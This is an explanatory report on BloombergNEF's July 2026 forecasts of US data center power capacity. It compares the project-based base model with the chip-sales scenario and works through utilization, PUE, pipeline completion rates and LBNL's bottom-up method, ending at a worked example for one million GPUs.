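# BloombergNEF's July 2026 chip-based and base forecasts of US data center power demand

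## What did BloombergNEF publish in July 2026, and what do its gigawatts measure?

Data centers, which house the computers that store data, run online services and increasingly train and run AI models, are the fastest-growing source of electricity demand in the United States, according to *Powering Intelligence 2026*, a study by EPRI, the power industry's nonprofit research institute. Anyone planning a power plant or transmission line must therefore estimate how many more data centers developers will build. BloombergNEF (BNEF), a research firm that sells such forecasts, published a new outlook for US data center capacity on July 21, 2026. It contains two widely different forecasts, one based on construction projects and the other on expected sales of AI chips.

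BNEF is the energy research business of Bloomberg, the financial data and news company. Bloomberg Intelligence, a separate research group in the same company, covers companies and industries for subscribers to the Bloomberg Terminal, a data service for finance professionals. For the second forecast, BNEF's analysts converted Bloomberg Intelligence's outlook for AI chip sales into gigawatts.

Only BNEF's clients can read the full report, and only Terminal clients can read the chip outlook. The main public document is a short article, BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026). BNEF's analysts also discussed the estimates at a briefing the day after publication, which Utility Dive covered. Some figures are public only because reporters printed them. Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*, for example,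 draws on an interview with Mark Daly, who co-wrote the report and runs technology and innovation research at BNEF.

The headline figures for the US come from BloombergNEF's own article:

| Forecast | Figure | Year | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 118 GW | 2030 | All installed capacity |
| Base model | 194 GW | 2035 | All installed capacity |
| AI chip scenario | 207 GW | 2033 | Capacity added from 2023 to 2033, for AI servers only |

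For its base model, BNEF tracks data center projects and estimates which of them developers will finish, and when. For the AI chip scenario, it starts from expected chip sales and calculates how much data center capacity those chips would need if nothing else limited construction.

BNEF offers its chip-based figure of 207 GW as an upper bound. That figure is a sum of capacity additions, the US part of the 325 GW that BNEF's scenario adds worldwide over the decade. It excludes capacity that was already running before 2023 and servers that do ordinary work such as hosting websites. The base model's numbers are totals of all capacity operating at the end of the year, old and new, for AI or anything else. Because the 207 GW and 194 GW figures measure different things and are for different dates, their closeness does not show that the forecasts nearly agree.

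### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. It is a unit of power, the rate at which something uses or supplies electricity. Bloomberg's *What AI Bubble?* (2025) equates one gigawatt with roughly the output of a single nuclear reactor, or enough for around 750,000 US homes. Energy is power multiplied by time, and a country's energy use is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year.

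Installed capacity is the most power that data centers already in operation can use, whether or not they draw all of it. The US had just over 47 GW at the end of 2025, according to a BNEF estimate reported by Utility Dive. A lot of capacity sits partly idle, because a new building may open with half its racks empty and servers draw less when they have less to do. The industry's own term is "live capacity", which includes operational space that no tenant has rented yet, according to the glossary in *Global Data Centre Index* (2024) by DC Byte, a firm that tracks the data center market.

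Utilization, the average power drawn divided by capacity, connects capacity to energy. Capacity here means the installed capacity in BNEF's US forecasts. BNEF's 2025 outlook *Power for AI* (Kou and Limandibhratha) put US capacity at almost 35 GW in 2024 and average consumption at 16 gigawatt-hours per hour, or an average draw of 16 GW. That is a utilization of about 46%. For 2035, it forecast 78 GW of capacity and an average draw of 49 GW, or about 63% utilization.

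Gülen (2025) reported in *Data center power demand to triple by 2035* that by December 2025 BNEF had moved to higher rates, 59% at the time and 69% in 2035. The increase makes sense because BNEF expects AI to take up a growing share of capacity, and AI work keeps the machines busier. The jump in the present-day figure, from 46% for 2024 to 59% a year later, is more worrying because it probably reflects a change in data or method as well as a change in actual use.

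Here is the conversion for the base model's 2035 figure, using the December rate:

194 GW × 0.69 = 134 GW of average draw

134 GW × 8.76 = about 1,170 TWh a year

This figure is calculated from BNEF's numbers, not published by BNEF, and the July report may use a different utilization rate. At the 63% rate from the earlier outlook, the figure drops to about 1,070 TWh. The difference is roughly what a dozen large nuclear reactors would generate in a year.

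The chip scenario seems to use a similar utilization rate. *彭博预计到2035年，美国数据中心用电量将增至目前4倍* (2026), an account of the report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, mentions 1,935 TWh of additional data center consumption worldwide by 2033 if AI adoption stays fast. If that figure corresponds to the scenario's 325 GW, as seems likely, the implied utilization is 68%.

### Capacity, demand and the share of US electricity

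BNEF's July article describes its gigawatts as installed capacity, but news coverage mostly presented them as "demand". Utility Dive reported 118 GW of demand from the sector in 2030. Tom's Hardware wrote in the headline of *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) that usage "will rocket to 194 gigawatts". Latitude Media used "power demand" in its headline and "power capacity" in its story.

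BloombergNEF itself has used "power demand" for two different quantities within a year. *AI and the Power Grid*, the public note on the December outlook, opens with a forecast that data center "power demand" will reach 106 GW by 2035. In November 2026, BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) used the same phrase for 2,354 TWh worldwide in 2035, which is an amount of energy.

The loose usage is understandable, because a utility that agrees to supply a 1 GW campus has to be ready for close to 1 GW at the campus's peak, whatever the yearly average turns out to be, and planners call that demand too. (Some of the load may never reach the utility, because developers also plan on-site gas, meaning gas-fired generation that supplies the data center directly.) But it leads to errors when someone converts gigawatts into energy. Data centers drawing 194 GW around the clock would use about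 1,700 TWh a year, 45% more than the figure worked out above.

It also distorts growth rates. Capacity grows fourfold, from 47 GW to 194 GW, and IT之家 reported in its headline that electricity use would rise to four times its present level. But if utilization also climbs from 59% to 69%, electricity use rises nearly fivefold. Kou and Limandibhratha warned in 2025 that energy consumption would grow faster than capacity.

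BNEF itself converts its forecast into energy, as shares of US electricity consumption. Latitude Media gives BNEF's figures as 5.9% now and about 20% in 2035, and Tom's Hardware adds a share of around 12% for 2030. For most purposes these percentages are a better guide to the forecast than the gigawatts, because they already account for the hours when capacity is idle. But they also depend on a forecast of how much electricity everyone else will use. If 1,170 TWh is 20% of the total in 2035, the total is about 5,900 TWh. The same calculation for today (47 GW at 59% utilization, and a 5.9% share) gives about 4,100 TWh. On those assumptions, data centers account for roughly half of the growth in US electricity use over the decade.

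EPRI estimates that data centers use 4% to 5% of US electricity today and projects that they will use 9% to 17% by 2030. BNEF's 12% projection for 2030 falls within that range, but its 5.9% estimate for today is higher than EPRI's.

### Whole buildings or just the computers

The word "capacity" is still ambiguous, because it can refer to the power drawn by the computing equipment or by the whole facility. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* lists servers, storage and networking equipment among the uses of a data center's electricity, along with cooling, backup power systems and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.3, a facility whose computing equipment draws 1 GW draws 1.3 GW in total.

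Much of the industry reports only the power for computers. DC Byte defines "IT power" as the net capacity available to servers in a data hall, and notes that cooling limits this capacity as much as wiring does, so adding servers may overheat a hall that still has electricity to spare. BNEF uses this measure too. Arnold reports in *New Data Center Hotspots Are Emerging* that the US has 29.9 GW of live "IT capacity (or compute capacity)".

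That is far below the 47 GW of installed capacity in the July report. If PUE explained the whole difference, it would have to be about 1.57, with cooling and other overheads using more than half as much power as the computers. Some of the gap could equally come from different dates or a wider count of facilities, and BNEF's public article includes no definition that would show which explanation is right.

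The electricity shares offer a rough test of whether BNEF's installed capacity needs to be multiplied by PUE. At 59% utilization, with no allowance for PUE, 47 GW comes to 243 TWh. If that is 5.9% of US electricity, the whole country uses about 4,100 TWh. Kou and Limandibhratha's figures for 2024 (an average draw of 16 GW and a 3.5% share) imply a similar national total of about 4,000 TWh. Multiplying the 243 TWh by a PUE of 1.3 would raise the implied national total to about 5,400 TWh, which is far too high. So either the 47 GW covers whole facilities, or BNEF's utilization rate already accounts for cooling. In both cases, multiplying the installed capacity by PUE would overstate the terawatt-hours.

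The advice is reversed for a forecast that starts from chips. An AI accelerator is a chip designed for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a custom chip like Google's TPU. Its maker publishes its rated power, which is the maximum it can draw. Adding up the rated power of every accelerator sold gives a figure for the chips alone. To estimate data center demand, a forecaster then has to add the power used by the rest of each server and by cooling.

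### Who builds, and what the pipeline is

BNEF also sorts capacity by developer. Its July article classes Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon Web Services as hyperscalers and all other developers as non-hyperscalers. The four hyperscalers controlled 42% of US data center capacity in 2025, according to Kou and Limandibhratha. Non-hyperscalers include colocation companies, which rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own computers, and neoclouds, which own GPUs and rent out their use.

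The label describes a site's developer, which may not be the company that uses it. In the six months to March 2026, hyperscalers signed leases for neocloud computing capacity that could be worth more than $100 billion, according to *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026). Much of the capacity BNEF classes as non-hyperscaler may therefore run hyperscalers' work.

The project pipeline consists of data centers that companies have announced, committed to or begun to build but that are not yet operating. Some of these stages are much stronger evidence than others that a project will be completed. In DC Byte's glossary, a project is "early stage" while it lacks something essential, such as land, a power supply or government approval. It becomes "committed" once the developer has secured these, or if the developer's record is strong enough to be trusted without them, and "under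 construction" when the mechanical and electrical equipment is being installed.

The largest capacity figures are for projects in the early stages. BloombergNEF reports that the announced US pipeline grew by 101 GW between December 2025 and July 2026. According to Arnold, the US had 15.9 GW of IT capacity under construction at the end of September 2025.

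## How does the base model get from announced projects to 118 GW?

BNEF builds its base model from individual data centers. Its analysts keep a list of sites, sort them by stage of development, estimate when each unfinished site could open and how much of its capacity developers will finish, and add up the results by region and year. BNEF has publicly described most of these steps, at least in outline. It has said least about how much capacity it expects developers to finish, the assumption that probably affects the result most.

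### The list of projects

BloombergNEF maintains a database of data centers worldwide, with the capacity, owner and status of each. Some of the data seems to come from DC Byte, which BNEF credits alongside itself as a source for its charts. The status categories (live, under construction, committed and early-stage) also match DC Byte's.

BloombergNEF's *2026 Sustainable Energy in America Factbook* (2026), a yearly survey of the US energy sector, shows how much data center capacity was at each stage at the end of March 2025. The US had 23 GW of live capacity and another 48 GW under construction or committed, with land, power and permits confirmed. Early-stage projects brought the total to 236 GW, so they accounted for about 165 GW, more than three times the capacity under construction or committed.

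The 236 GW figure is uncertain because BNEF prints it beside a chart of the same four stages whose scale stops at 90 GW. BNEF doesn't explain the mismatch. Either the chart uses a narrower definition of "early stage" or one of the two is wrong.

The Factbook counts these stages in IT capacity, but the forecast almost certainly counts whole facilities. In the same Factbook, BNEF puts US data center "power demand" at 41 GW for 2025 and defines the term as the electricity used by the entire facility. In July, it put installed capacity at the end of 2025 at just over 47 GW, which Utility Dive reported was 16% more than BNEF had forecast. Adding 16% to 41 GW gives 47.6 GW, so the two figures seem to belong to the same series. If so, the 118 GW and 194 GW forecasts that continue the series also include cooling and other overheads.

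BNEF must therefore scale up its IT figures at some point, by a factor it has not published. EESI's *Understanding Load Growth and Energy Affordability* (2026), slides from a briefing for policymakers, includes BNEF's whole-facility figures for earlier years. They rise from 8 GW in 2015 to 34 GW in 2024. The 2024 figure is about one and a half times the live IT capacity that BNEF counted a few months later.

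The database is also out of date. The Factbook came out in February 2026, but its actual figures for data centers stop at March 2025. Arnold describes a similar delay in construction data. Worldwide, 16% less capacity entered construction in the third quarter of 2025 than in the previous quarter. BNEF attributed the drop to late reporting because nobody it spoke to in the industry had noticed a slowdown.

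### When a project would open

To place a project in a particular year, BloombergNEF needs to know how long development takes. It divides development into preconstruction, when the developer secures land, power and permits, and construction. It says hyperscalers now take 5.3 years in total and other developers take 8.4. Most of the difference is in preconstruction, which takes hyperscalers 3 years and others 5.7. Construction takes hyperscalers about 2.3 years and others about 2.7.

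Suppose that a hyperscaler and another developer each announce a 1 GW data center in July 2026, that development starts on the day of the announcement, and that each site opens all at once. BNEF's averages would give these dates:

| Developer | Announcement | Construction starts | Opening | First year-end total that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | July 2026 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 | 2031 |
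| Other developer | July 2026 | Early 2032 | Late 2034 | 2034 |

The two projects add nothing to the 118 GW forecast for 2030 but count toward the 194 GW forecast for 2035. A delay of little more than a year would remove the slower one from the 2035 total too.

Going by the same averages, a hyperscaler's project would have had to start by about September 2025 to open by the end of 2030, and another developer's by about August 2022. The 2030 forecast therefore rests mostly on projects that already have their land and power or will have them soon. Most of the early-stage capacity can add to demand only in the 2030s.

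BNEF wrote in its December 2025 report, which Gülen quotes, that "developments in earlier stages affect the tail end of our forecast the most". BNEF was then using a single average of about seven years for all developers. The December revision, which Bloomberg attributed mainly to a wave of early-stage projects, fits this pattern. It raised the 2035 forecast by 36%. The 2030 forecast rose by only 21%, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *U.S. Data Centers May Need Even More Power*.

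In real projects, a developer may have spent years on land and permits before announcing anything, and a large campus can open one building at a time. BNEF has not said publicly whether its model measures a project's timeline from the announcement or an earlier step, or whether it counts large campuses in phases.

### Why the forecast rose in July

BNEF has now published three forecasts for US data centers in fifteen months. The 2030 figures for April and December 2025 in this table are calculated from the percentages by which BNEF later raised them:

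| Date of forecast | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 64 GW | 78 GW |
| December 2025 | About 78 GW | 106 GW |
| July 2026 | 118 GW | 194 GW |

The July revision was by far the larger of the two, at 52% for 2030 and 83% for 2035. BloombergNEF says there were several reasons, the biggest being that the announced pipeline had grown by 101 GW since December. Nathalie Limandibhratha, who works on US power at BNEF, gave a longer period at the July briefing, saying that BNEF had added about 100 GW of project capacity "in the last year", Utility Dive reported. If both statements are right, nearly all of the year's growth came in its last seven months.

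New projects explain only part of the 88 GW increase in the 2035 forecast. If the 101 GW of new announcements were the only cause, BNEF would have to expect 87% of that capacity to be open by 2035, which is implausibly high for such new projects. About 6 GW of the increase comes from a higher starting point, because BNEF had underestimated what was already running in 2025. The rest presumably comes from older projects that BNEF now considers more likely or expects sooner.

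The 40 GW increase in the 2030 forecast is harder to explain. BNEF says the larger pipeline raised the capacity likely to come online by then, but at its own average speeds, a project that started after December 2025 would open in 2031 at the earliest. Many of the newly listed projects may have been well advanced when BNEF added them to its database. BNEF may also expect the first buildings on large campuses to open years before the last ones.

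Faster development would also help, and BNEF says that development times are shortening and that this affects its forecast. But the published averages show little sign of it. In 2025, Kou and Limandibhratha gave 4.8 years before construction and 2.4 years of building, or 7.2 years in total. Weighting the July 2026 averages by each group's share of existing capacity (42% for hyperscalers) gives 7.1 years. Weighting them by new capacity, most of which belongs to the slower group, would give more than 7.2 years. BNEF may have evidence of faster development among recent projects that isn't visible in these averages, but it has not published it.

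In the new forecast, capacity grows by 71 GW in the five years to 2030 and by 76 GW in the following five. This is 14 or 15 GW a year, compared with a rise of 6 GW in 2024 in BNEF's historical series. But the percentage growth rate drops from about 20% a year to about 10%.

One would expect a slowdown like that from a model that counts only known projects. A data center that a hyperscaler announces in 2029 could open in 2034, but no database includes it today. BNEF's public documents mention no allowance for unannounced projects. Without one, the 2035 total leaves them out, and the forecast for 2035 will tend to rise with each edition as long as developers keep announcing projects, even if BNEF's view of the existing ones doesn't change.

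### Who builds the capacity

The July forecast is the first in which BloombergNEF separates hyperscalers from other developers. It expects hyperscalers to have 57 GW in 2035 and other developers to have 138 GW (the sum is 195 GW because of rounding). BloombergNEF says hyperscaler capacity triples over the decade and other capacity nearly quintuples, which implies starting points of about 19 GW and 28 GW.

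So the slower group accounts for about 110 of the 148 GW of growth, roughly three quarters, which makes the forecast sensitive to the 8.4-year average. At that pace, a project has to start by about August 2027 to open by the end of 2035. If BNEF is right about both the total and the timing, nearly all of those 110 GW should be in development by the second half of 2027, which can be checked in its database.

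Many of the companies in this group have never built a data center this large, and some have never built one at all, so how fast they will build is uncertain.

### What the capacity is for

BloombergNEF estimates that AI training and inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests) will take up "more than half" of US data center capacity. Tom's Hardware wrote that "nearly half" of the projected capacity would serve AI. ITdaily's *AI data centers could consume a fifth of all US power* put AI's share at about half of the nearly 200 GW that BloombergNEF expects within ten years.

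All three describe a share of capacity, not of electricity use or chips. ITdaily clearly means the 2035 total, and Tom's Hardware appears to. BNEF's article gives no year, but AI's share is rising, so its "more than half" probably also refers to the end of the forecast. If so, the accounts differ only on whether the share is above or below 50%, and AI capacity in 2035 is about 97 GW either way.

How BNEF defines its categories could change the share by more than that. It lists colocation as the next largest category after AI, but colocation tenants can fill their space with AI servers. Counting all AI servers, including those in colocation space, might put the share well above half.

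AI's share has risen since December, when BNEF expected AI to make up nearly 40% of computing in 2035, according to Gülen. Treated as a share of capacity, that would have been about 42 GW out of 106 GW. On that basis, the AI forecast has more than doubled and accounts for about 55 GW of the 88 GW revision. The other 33 GW is in categories such as colocation, though some of it may be AI work under another label.

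### Where it goes

BNEF also divides its forecast by grid region. The largest market is PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from the Mid-Atlantic to the Midwest, including northern Virginia's data center cluster. PJM had about 16 GW at the end of 2025, a third of the national total, according to BNEF estimates reported by Utility Dive. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of Texas, had 8.9 GW. In their 2025 outlook, Kou and Limandibhratha expected PJM to remain the largest market through 2035, followed by ERCOT and then the Southeast.

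July press reports gave BNEF's regional forecasts for 2035 as shares of each region's electricity. Tom's Hardware reported that data centers would use 34% of the electricity in PJM and 22% in ERCOT, compared with 20% nationwide. Converting those shares to gigawatts would require BNEF's forecast of all other electricity use in each region.

The December forecast did include regional figures in gigawatts, but they are now out of date. BNEF expected Texas to reach 14 GW by 2035, according to Axios (2025), and the ERCOT region alone was already at almost two thirds of that level by the end of 2025.

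BloombergNEF's December figure for PJM, 31 GW by 2030, is much more likely to be total capacity than additions. The sentence in BNEF's public note is missing a verb ("data center capacity could 31GW by 2030"), and Utility Dive took it to mean 31 GW of additions. But that would have raised PJM's capacity from 16 GW to 47 GW, or 60% of the US capacity BNEF then expected.

Within these regions, the project list shows developers moving away from the established centers. BloombergNEF describes northern Virginia as close to saturation, with new projects going to the central and southern parts of the state. In Georgia, projects are spreading beyond Atlanta. Texas developers are instead moving toward cities, converting former cryptocurrency mines closer to population centers and fiber-optic lines. A project's region affects the forecast because some grids can connect new customers much sooner than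 others.

### The completion rates

Mark Daly, the report's co-author, told Latitude Media that BNEF estimates how much of the pipeline developers will finish by applying historic build rates, the proportion of past projects that developers completed. He acknowledged that these rates could be "too generous" now that labor and equipment are scarce and data centers are unpopular with voters of both parties.

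BNEF has not published the rates. It hasn't said how they differ between a project under construction and one that has only been announced, or whether it assigns better odds to a hyperscaler's project than to a newcomer's.

The public figures allow only a rough estimate of the share of the pipeline that BNEF expects to open by 2035. Developers must open 147 GW by then to get from 47 GW to 194 GW, or more if any old sites close. The pipeline held about 213 GW in March 2025, if the Factbook's 236 GW is right and includes the live sites. BNEF has since reported another 101 GW, which brings the total to a little over 300 GW, not counting projects added between April and December 2025. On these numbers, BNEF expects no more than half of the pipeline to be open by 2035. If the pipeline figures are for IT capacity and need scaling up to whole facilities, the share drops to about a third.

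The base forecast discounts the pipeline heavily, and its total depends strongly on the size of that discount. With 300 GW in the pipeline, each ten-percentage-point change in the average completion rate moves the 2035 total by 30 GW.

Other evidence suggests that early projects should be discounted heavily. According to BloombergNEF's November 2026 study of grid policy, Ohio Power's pipeline of data center requests fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after the utility introduced a tariff that required large customers to commit money. Some of the requests that disappeared may have been duplicates. Patricia Taylor of the American Public Power Association told Utility Dive that developers commonly "shop around" the same project in neighboring areas. BNEF's database should contain fewer duplicates than a utility's queue because it tracks projects rather than requests for power, but a developer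 who announces two sites and intends to build one could still appear twice.

Tom's Hardware mentioned a projection that close to half of the data centers planned for 2026 would be delayed or canceled, which is probably a poor guide to the whole pipeline. SemiAnalysis, a research firm with its own data center database, traced the projection to a tracker run by Sightline and objected that such a list overrepresents large, publicly announced projects by inexperienced developers. Almost all the projects flagged as at risk had not yet started construction. By SemiAnalysis's count, two hyperscalers alone have more than 5 GW under construction on sites they are building for themselves.

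The objection supports giving each stage its own completion rate. It also suggests that errors in BNEF's rates would affect the 2035 forecast more than the 2030 one, since projects already under construction or committed make up more of the earlier total. In March 2025, projects in those two stages had 48 GW of IT capacity. Multiplied by 1.5, that is 72 GW, close to the 71 GW that the base model adds between 2025 and 2030. The match is partly coincidence, because some of that capacity opened during 2025 and other projects have since entered those stages. Still, it shows that developers could come close to 118 GW without finishing many projects that were in the early stage in early 2025, while reaching 194 GW would require them to finish a great many.

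BNEF's base model gives a single figure for each year, with no public range. EPRI uses similar state-level data on operating, under-construction and announced capacity, but publishes low, medium and high scenarios for 2030. Data centers' share of US electricity use is nearly twice as large in the high scenario as in the low one.

Without the completion rates, readers who aren't BNEF clients can't reproduce the 118 GW or work out how much of the 194 GW depends on early-stage projects. They also can't tell how much of the July increase came from new announcements and how much from a change in BNEF's assumptions. A reader who worries, as Daly does, that the rates are too generous can't recalculate the forecast with lower ones.

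## How does a forecast of chip sales become 207 GW?

BNEF bases its AI chip scenario on Bloomberg Intelligence's outlook for chip sales. In that scenario, the world adds up to 325 GW of capacity for AI servers between 2023 and 2033, 207 GW of it in the US.

The US part is 64% of the total. Tom's Hardware and ITdaily also report 64%, but as the US share of the world's AI chips in 2033, measured by power demand. The two shares would match if nearly all the AI chips running in 2033 had entered service since 2023, which is likely, or if BNEF applies a single US share to every year.

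BNEF has published the source of its sales forecast and the results, but very little about how it gets from one to the other. Its article says the gap between its two forecasts could close if owners replaced chips sooner, bought fewer or put more of them outside the US, so the model must contain assumptions about all three. The model also produces figures for earlier years, because Utility Dive reported a 42 GW gap between the two forecasts for 2030, but BNEF's public article doesn't give the chip-based forecast's figure for that year.

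The missing steps are easier to follow in a model whose workings are public. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), which does research for the US Department of Energy, estimate data center electricity use from shipments of computing equipment. Their *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's formulas and most of its assumptions. BNEF has its own model, which may use other values or combine some of the steps, but anyone who converts chip sales into gigawatts has to make most of the same choices.

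LBNL calls its approach "bottom-up" because it adds up the power of individual pieces of equipment. The previous edition, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), points out that, unlike a count of projects, this approach can't be inflated by proposed data centers that have yet to choose a power provider. Its main weakness, according to the report, is that shipment forecasts are fairly reliable in the near term, when buyers have already signed contracts, but become less accurate after that.

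### The sales forecast

Other forecasts show how much outlooks like Bloomberg Intelligence's vary. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026), a note by a semiconductor research firm, put the market for AI processors and accelerators at $220 billion in 2025 and forecast that it would pass $800 billion in 2030. Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, expects accelerator sales of $1.4 trillion in 2030, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨AMD料AI加速器市場規模2030年達1.4萬億美元*, a Hong Kong newspaper report. AMD sells accelerators, so it has an interest in a high forecast.

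SemiAnalysis's forecast of accelerator spending in 2030 is between the two. The company lowered it to $923 billion in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026).

These forecasts don't all count the same products, but the highest is about 75% above the lowest for a year only four years away. If everything else in the model stays the same, gigawatts rise in proportion to sales, so BNEF's 325 GW is an upper bound only if sales don't exceed Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast.

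EconoTimes attributes the SemiAnalysis cut to slower revenue growth at the leading AI labs, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 GW of US data center capacity. Companies don't want to buy chips they have nowhere to plug in, so a careful sales forecast already allows for some construction delays. The sales figures behind BNEF's scenario may therefore reflect some of the constraints that BNEF says the scenario leaves out. There is no public information on how far Bloomberg Intelligence's outlook reflects them.

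Analysts have also used chip supply to argue that forecasts of electricity demand are too high. London Economics International, a consultancy working for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, calculated that meeting projections of US data center load in 2030 would take 90% of the world's chip supply. It called this "unrealistic", Utility Dive reported. BNEF's scenario reaches 207 GW with 64% of the world's chips going to the US, so BNEF must assume far more chips than London Economics did, more power per chip, or both.

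### From revenue to servers

A forecast in dollars first has to become a number of chips:

accelerators shipped = accelerator revenue ÷ average selling price

LBNL buys its shipment data from the market research firm IDC and checks it against data from another firm, Omdia. According to Smith and colleagues, these firms forecast revenue, then estimate the average price of each product and the mix of products sold each quarter. The firms draw on server makers' production plans, spending by chip factories and output of the special memory that accelerators need.

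The result for the US is just over 7 million accelerators shipped in 2024 and 19 million in 2030. GPUs made up 73% of the 2024 shipments. The rest were custom chips, such as Google's TPUs and Meta's own accelerators. Custom chips are harder to count because their manufacturers usually report revenue from them as a single total, and the companies that design and use them rarely say how many they have installed.

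Unit forecasts can change a lot in a short time. LBNL has bought several editions of IDC's data since 2023, and the more recent ones cut the number of accelerators expected in 2030 by as much as half while raising the revenue forecast substantially. The market had moved toward fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips. Dividing the new revenue forecast by the old price would therefore have given far too many chips, and applying the old power rating to the new chip count would have greatly underestimated power demand.

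The forecast therefore depends on correctly estimating how much power each dollar of sales represents. IDC avoids part of the problem by counting future high-end GPUs in units of an existing one, Nvidia's B300. It converts them by the amount of silicon, so a later GPU with twice as much counts as two B300s. IDC reasons that the supply of silicon currently limits the market and that power use increases with silicon area. This method makes the forecast less sensitive to how manufacturers package their chips. It doesn't help with prices, and it would overstate power if later designs used less power for the same area of silicon.

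Smith and colleagues say the forecasts are especially uncertain beyond the period that orders cover, which is six months to two years. BNEF's scenario, published in July 2026, runs to 2033, so at least five of its roughly seven years are beyond that period.

LBNL next converts the number of chips into a number of servers, because a server's processors, memory and fans use power too. It allocates GPUs to servers that hold two, four or eight, and four is becoming the usual number. Nvidia's NVL72, a cabinet with 72 GPUs, consists of 18 units with four GPUs each, and LBNL counts each unit as a server. For custom chips, it assumes an average of five per server from 2026 onward. On these assumptions, the US received about 1.5 million accelerated servers in 2024 and will receive 4.4 million in 2030. LBNL then adds servers that do AI work without accelerators, in a fixed ratio to the accelerated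 servers.

The estimates also depend on how many chips go to the US. IDC estimates shipments of custom chips only for the whole world and uses the same totals for the US, which assumes that every chip goes to an American data center. LBNL keeps this assumption in its main case but notes that Google rents out TPUs in Taiwan and the Netherlands, among other places. BNEF explicitly estimates the US share at 64%, but its reasoning isn't public.

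### Rated power and the installed base

A server's rated power is usually the sum of the maximum power of each component. Smith and colleagues take the ratings of Nvidia-based servers from published specifications and use Omdia's estimates for chips by AMD, Amazon and Google. They then average the ratings of all servers shipped in a year, weighted by the number of each model shipped. After 2026 they hold the ratings of new servers with four GPUs constant, because they treat all future high-end GPUs as B300s.

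Not every server that has ever shipped is still running. LBNL calculates the installed base, the number of servers in operation, with two formulas:

installed base this year = installed base last year + shipments this year − retirements this year

retirements this year = shipments in the year one service life ago

LBNL assumes that accelerated servers last five years, so servers shipped in 2028 retire in 2033, and the installed base in 2033 consists of shipments from 2029 to 2033. According to IDC and Omdia, five years is typical of servers now in use, but LBNL also cites reports of accelerators that lasted one to three years and of others still in use after more than five.

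The chips' service life affects how to read BNEF's 325 GW of capacity "added" in 2023–2033. If 325 GW were the power of all chips sold, and owners scrapped each one after five years, only about 225 to 250 GW would be running at the end of 2033. This range assumes that the power of the chips sold each year grows by 20% to 30% annually, in which case chips from the last five years would make up 69% to 77% of the total. New chips can replace old ones in the same buildings, so the 225 to 250 GW is closer to what developers would have to build.

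BNEF doesn't say publicly whether the 207 GW excludes retired chips. It probably excludes at least some of them, since BNEF presents the figure as data center capacity. BNEF lists faster chip replacement among the things that would narrow the gap between its two forecasts, but that would be true whether or not the model includes retirements.

### Average power

For capacity, rated power is nearly enough. A building's wiring, transformers and cooling have to cope with the moment when its servers work hardest, even if that happens for only a few hours a year. Electricity use depends on what the servers draw the rest of the time as well, so LBNL needs an average:

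operational power = rated power × operational fraction

idle power = rated power × idle fraction

average power = operational power × computing utilization + idle power × (1 − computing utilization)

The operational fraction accounts for the difference between a server's rated power and what it draws when fully busy. "Computing utilization" is how much computing a server does over the year, as a share of the most it could do. LBNL calls this utilization, but in BNEF's forecasts, utilization means power drawn divided by installed capacity. An idle server has a computing utilization of zero but still draws power.

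Multiplying average power by the installed base and the hours in a year gives the energy that the servers use. LBNL does the same for storage and networking equipment, and then accounts for cooling and electrical losses:

total electricity use = electricity use of computing equipment × PUE

These are the main values in LBNL's reference case:

| Assumption | Reference value | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
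| Service life of accelerated servers | 5 years | Capacity and energy |
| Idle power of AI servers | 20% of rated power | Energy |
| Computing utilization, training | 80% | Energy |
| Computing utilization, inference | 20% in 2030 | Energy |
| Training's share of AI server power | About 35% in 2024, 20% in 2030 | Energy |
| PUE of facilities for AI | 1.145 in 2024, 1.136 in 2030 | Capacity and energy |

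The 20% for idle power comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a hardware architect at a large chipmaker told LBNL it was right. Other industry experts thought the share could reach 50% in commercial data centers, where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly to users. For computing utilization, LBNL had almost no measurements and relied on what people in the industry told it.

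The figure for inference is low even though AI companies complain of a shortage of chips. LBNL explains that an operator needs enough servers for the busiest hours, when many users send requests at once, and that much of this equipment is little used overnight. The previous edition assumed 40%, but several experts told LBNL that this was much too high, and the new edition halved it.

AI facilities have a far lower PUE than the average for all US data centers, largely because liquid cooling takes less energy. Smith and colleagues put the US average at 1.45 in 2024. It is unclear whether the 207 GW in BNEF's scenario covers whole facilities or only computing equipment, but the low PUE means this matters fairly little. If the figure covers only computing equipment, whole facilities would need about 236 GW, or 14% more. The difference would be several times as large for older kinds of data centers.

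### One million accelerators

Suppose a company installs one million high-end GPUs in servers with four GPUs each, and each server has a rated power of 7 kilowatts (kW). That is a round figure for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. It covers the whole server but not separate storage and networking equipment.

1,000,000 GPUs ÷ 4 = 250,000 servers

250,000 servers × 7 kW = 1.75 GW of rated power

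1.75 GW × 1.14 = 2.0 GW of facility capacity

So a million of these GPUs need about 2 GW. An extra kilowatt per server would add nearly 0.3 GW. The last line slightly understates peak cooling demand, because PUE is a yearly average and cooling uses the most power on hot days.

How much electricity the GPUs use depends on their work. This table applies LBNL's values for idle power and computing utilization, with an operational fraction of 1, meaning that a fully busy server draws its full rated power:

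| Use of the GPUs | Facility capacity | Average draw | Electricity use per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 2.0 GW | 1.68 GW | 14.7 TWh |
| Inference only | 2.0 GW | 0.72 GW | 6.3 TWh |
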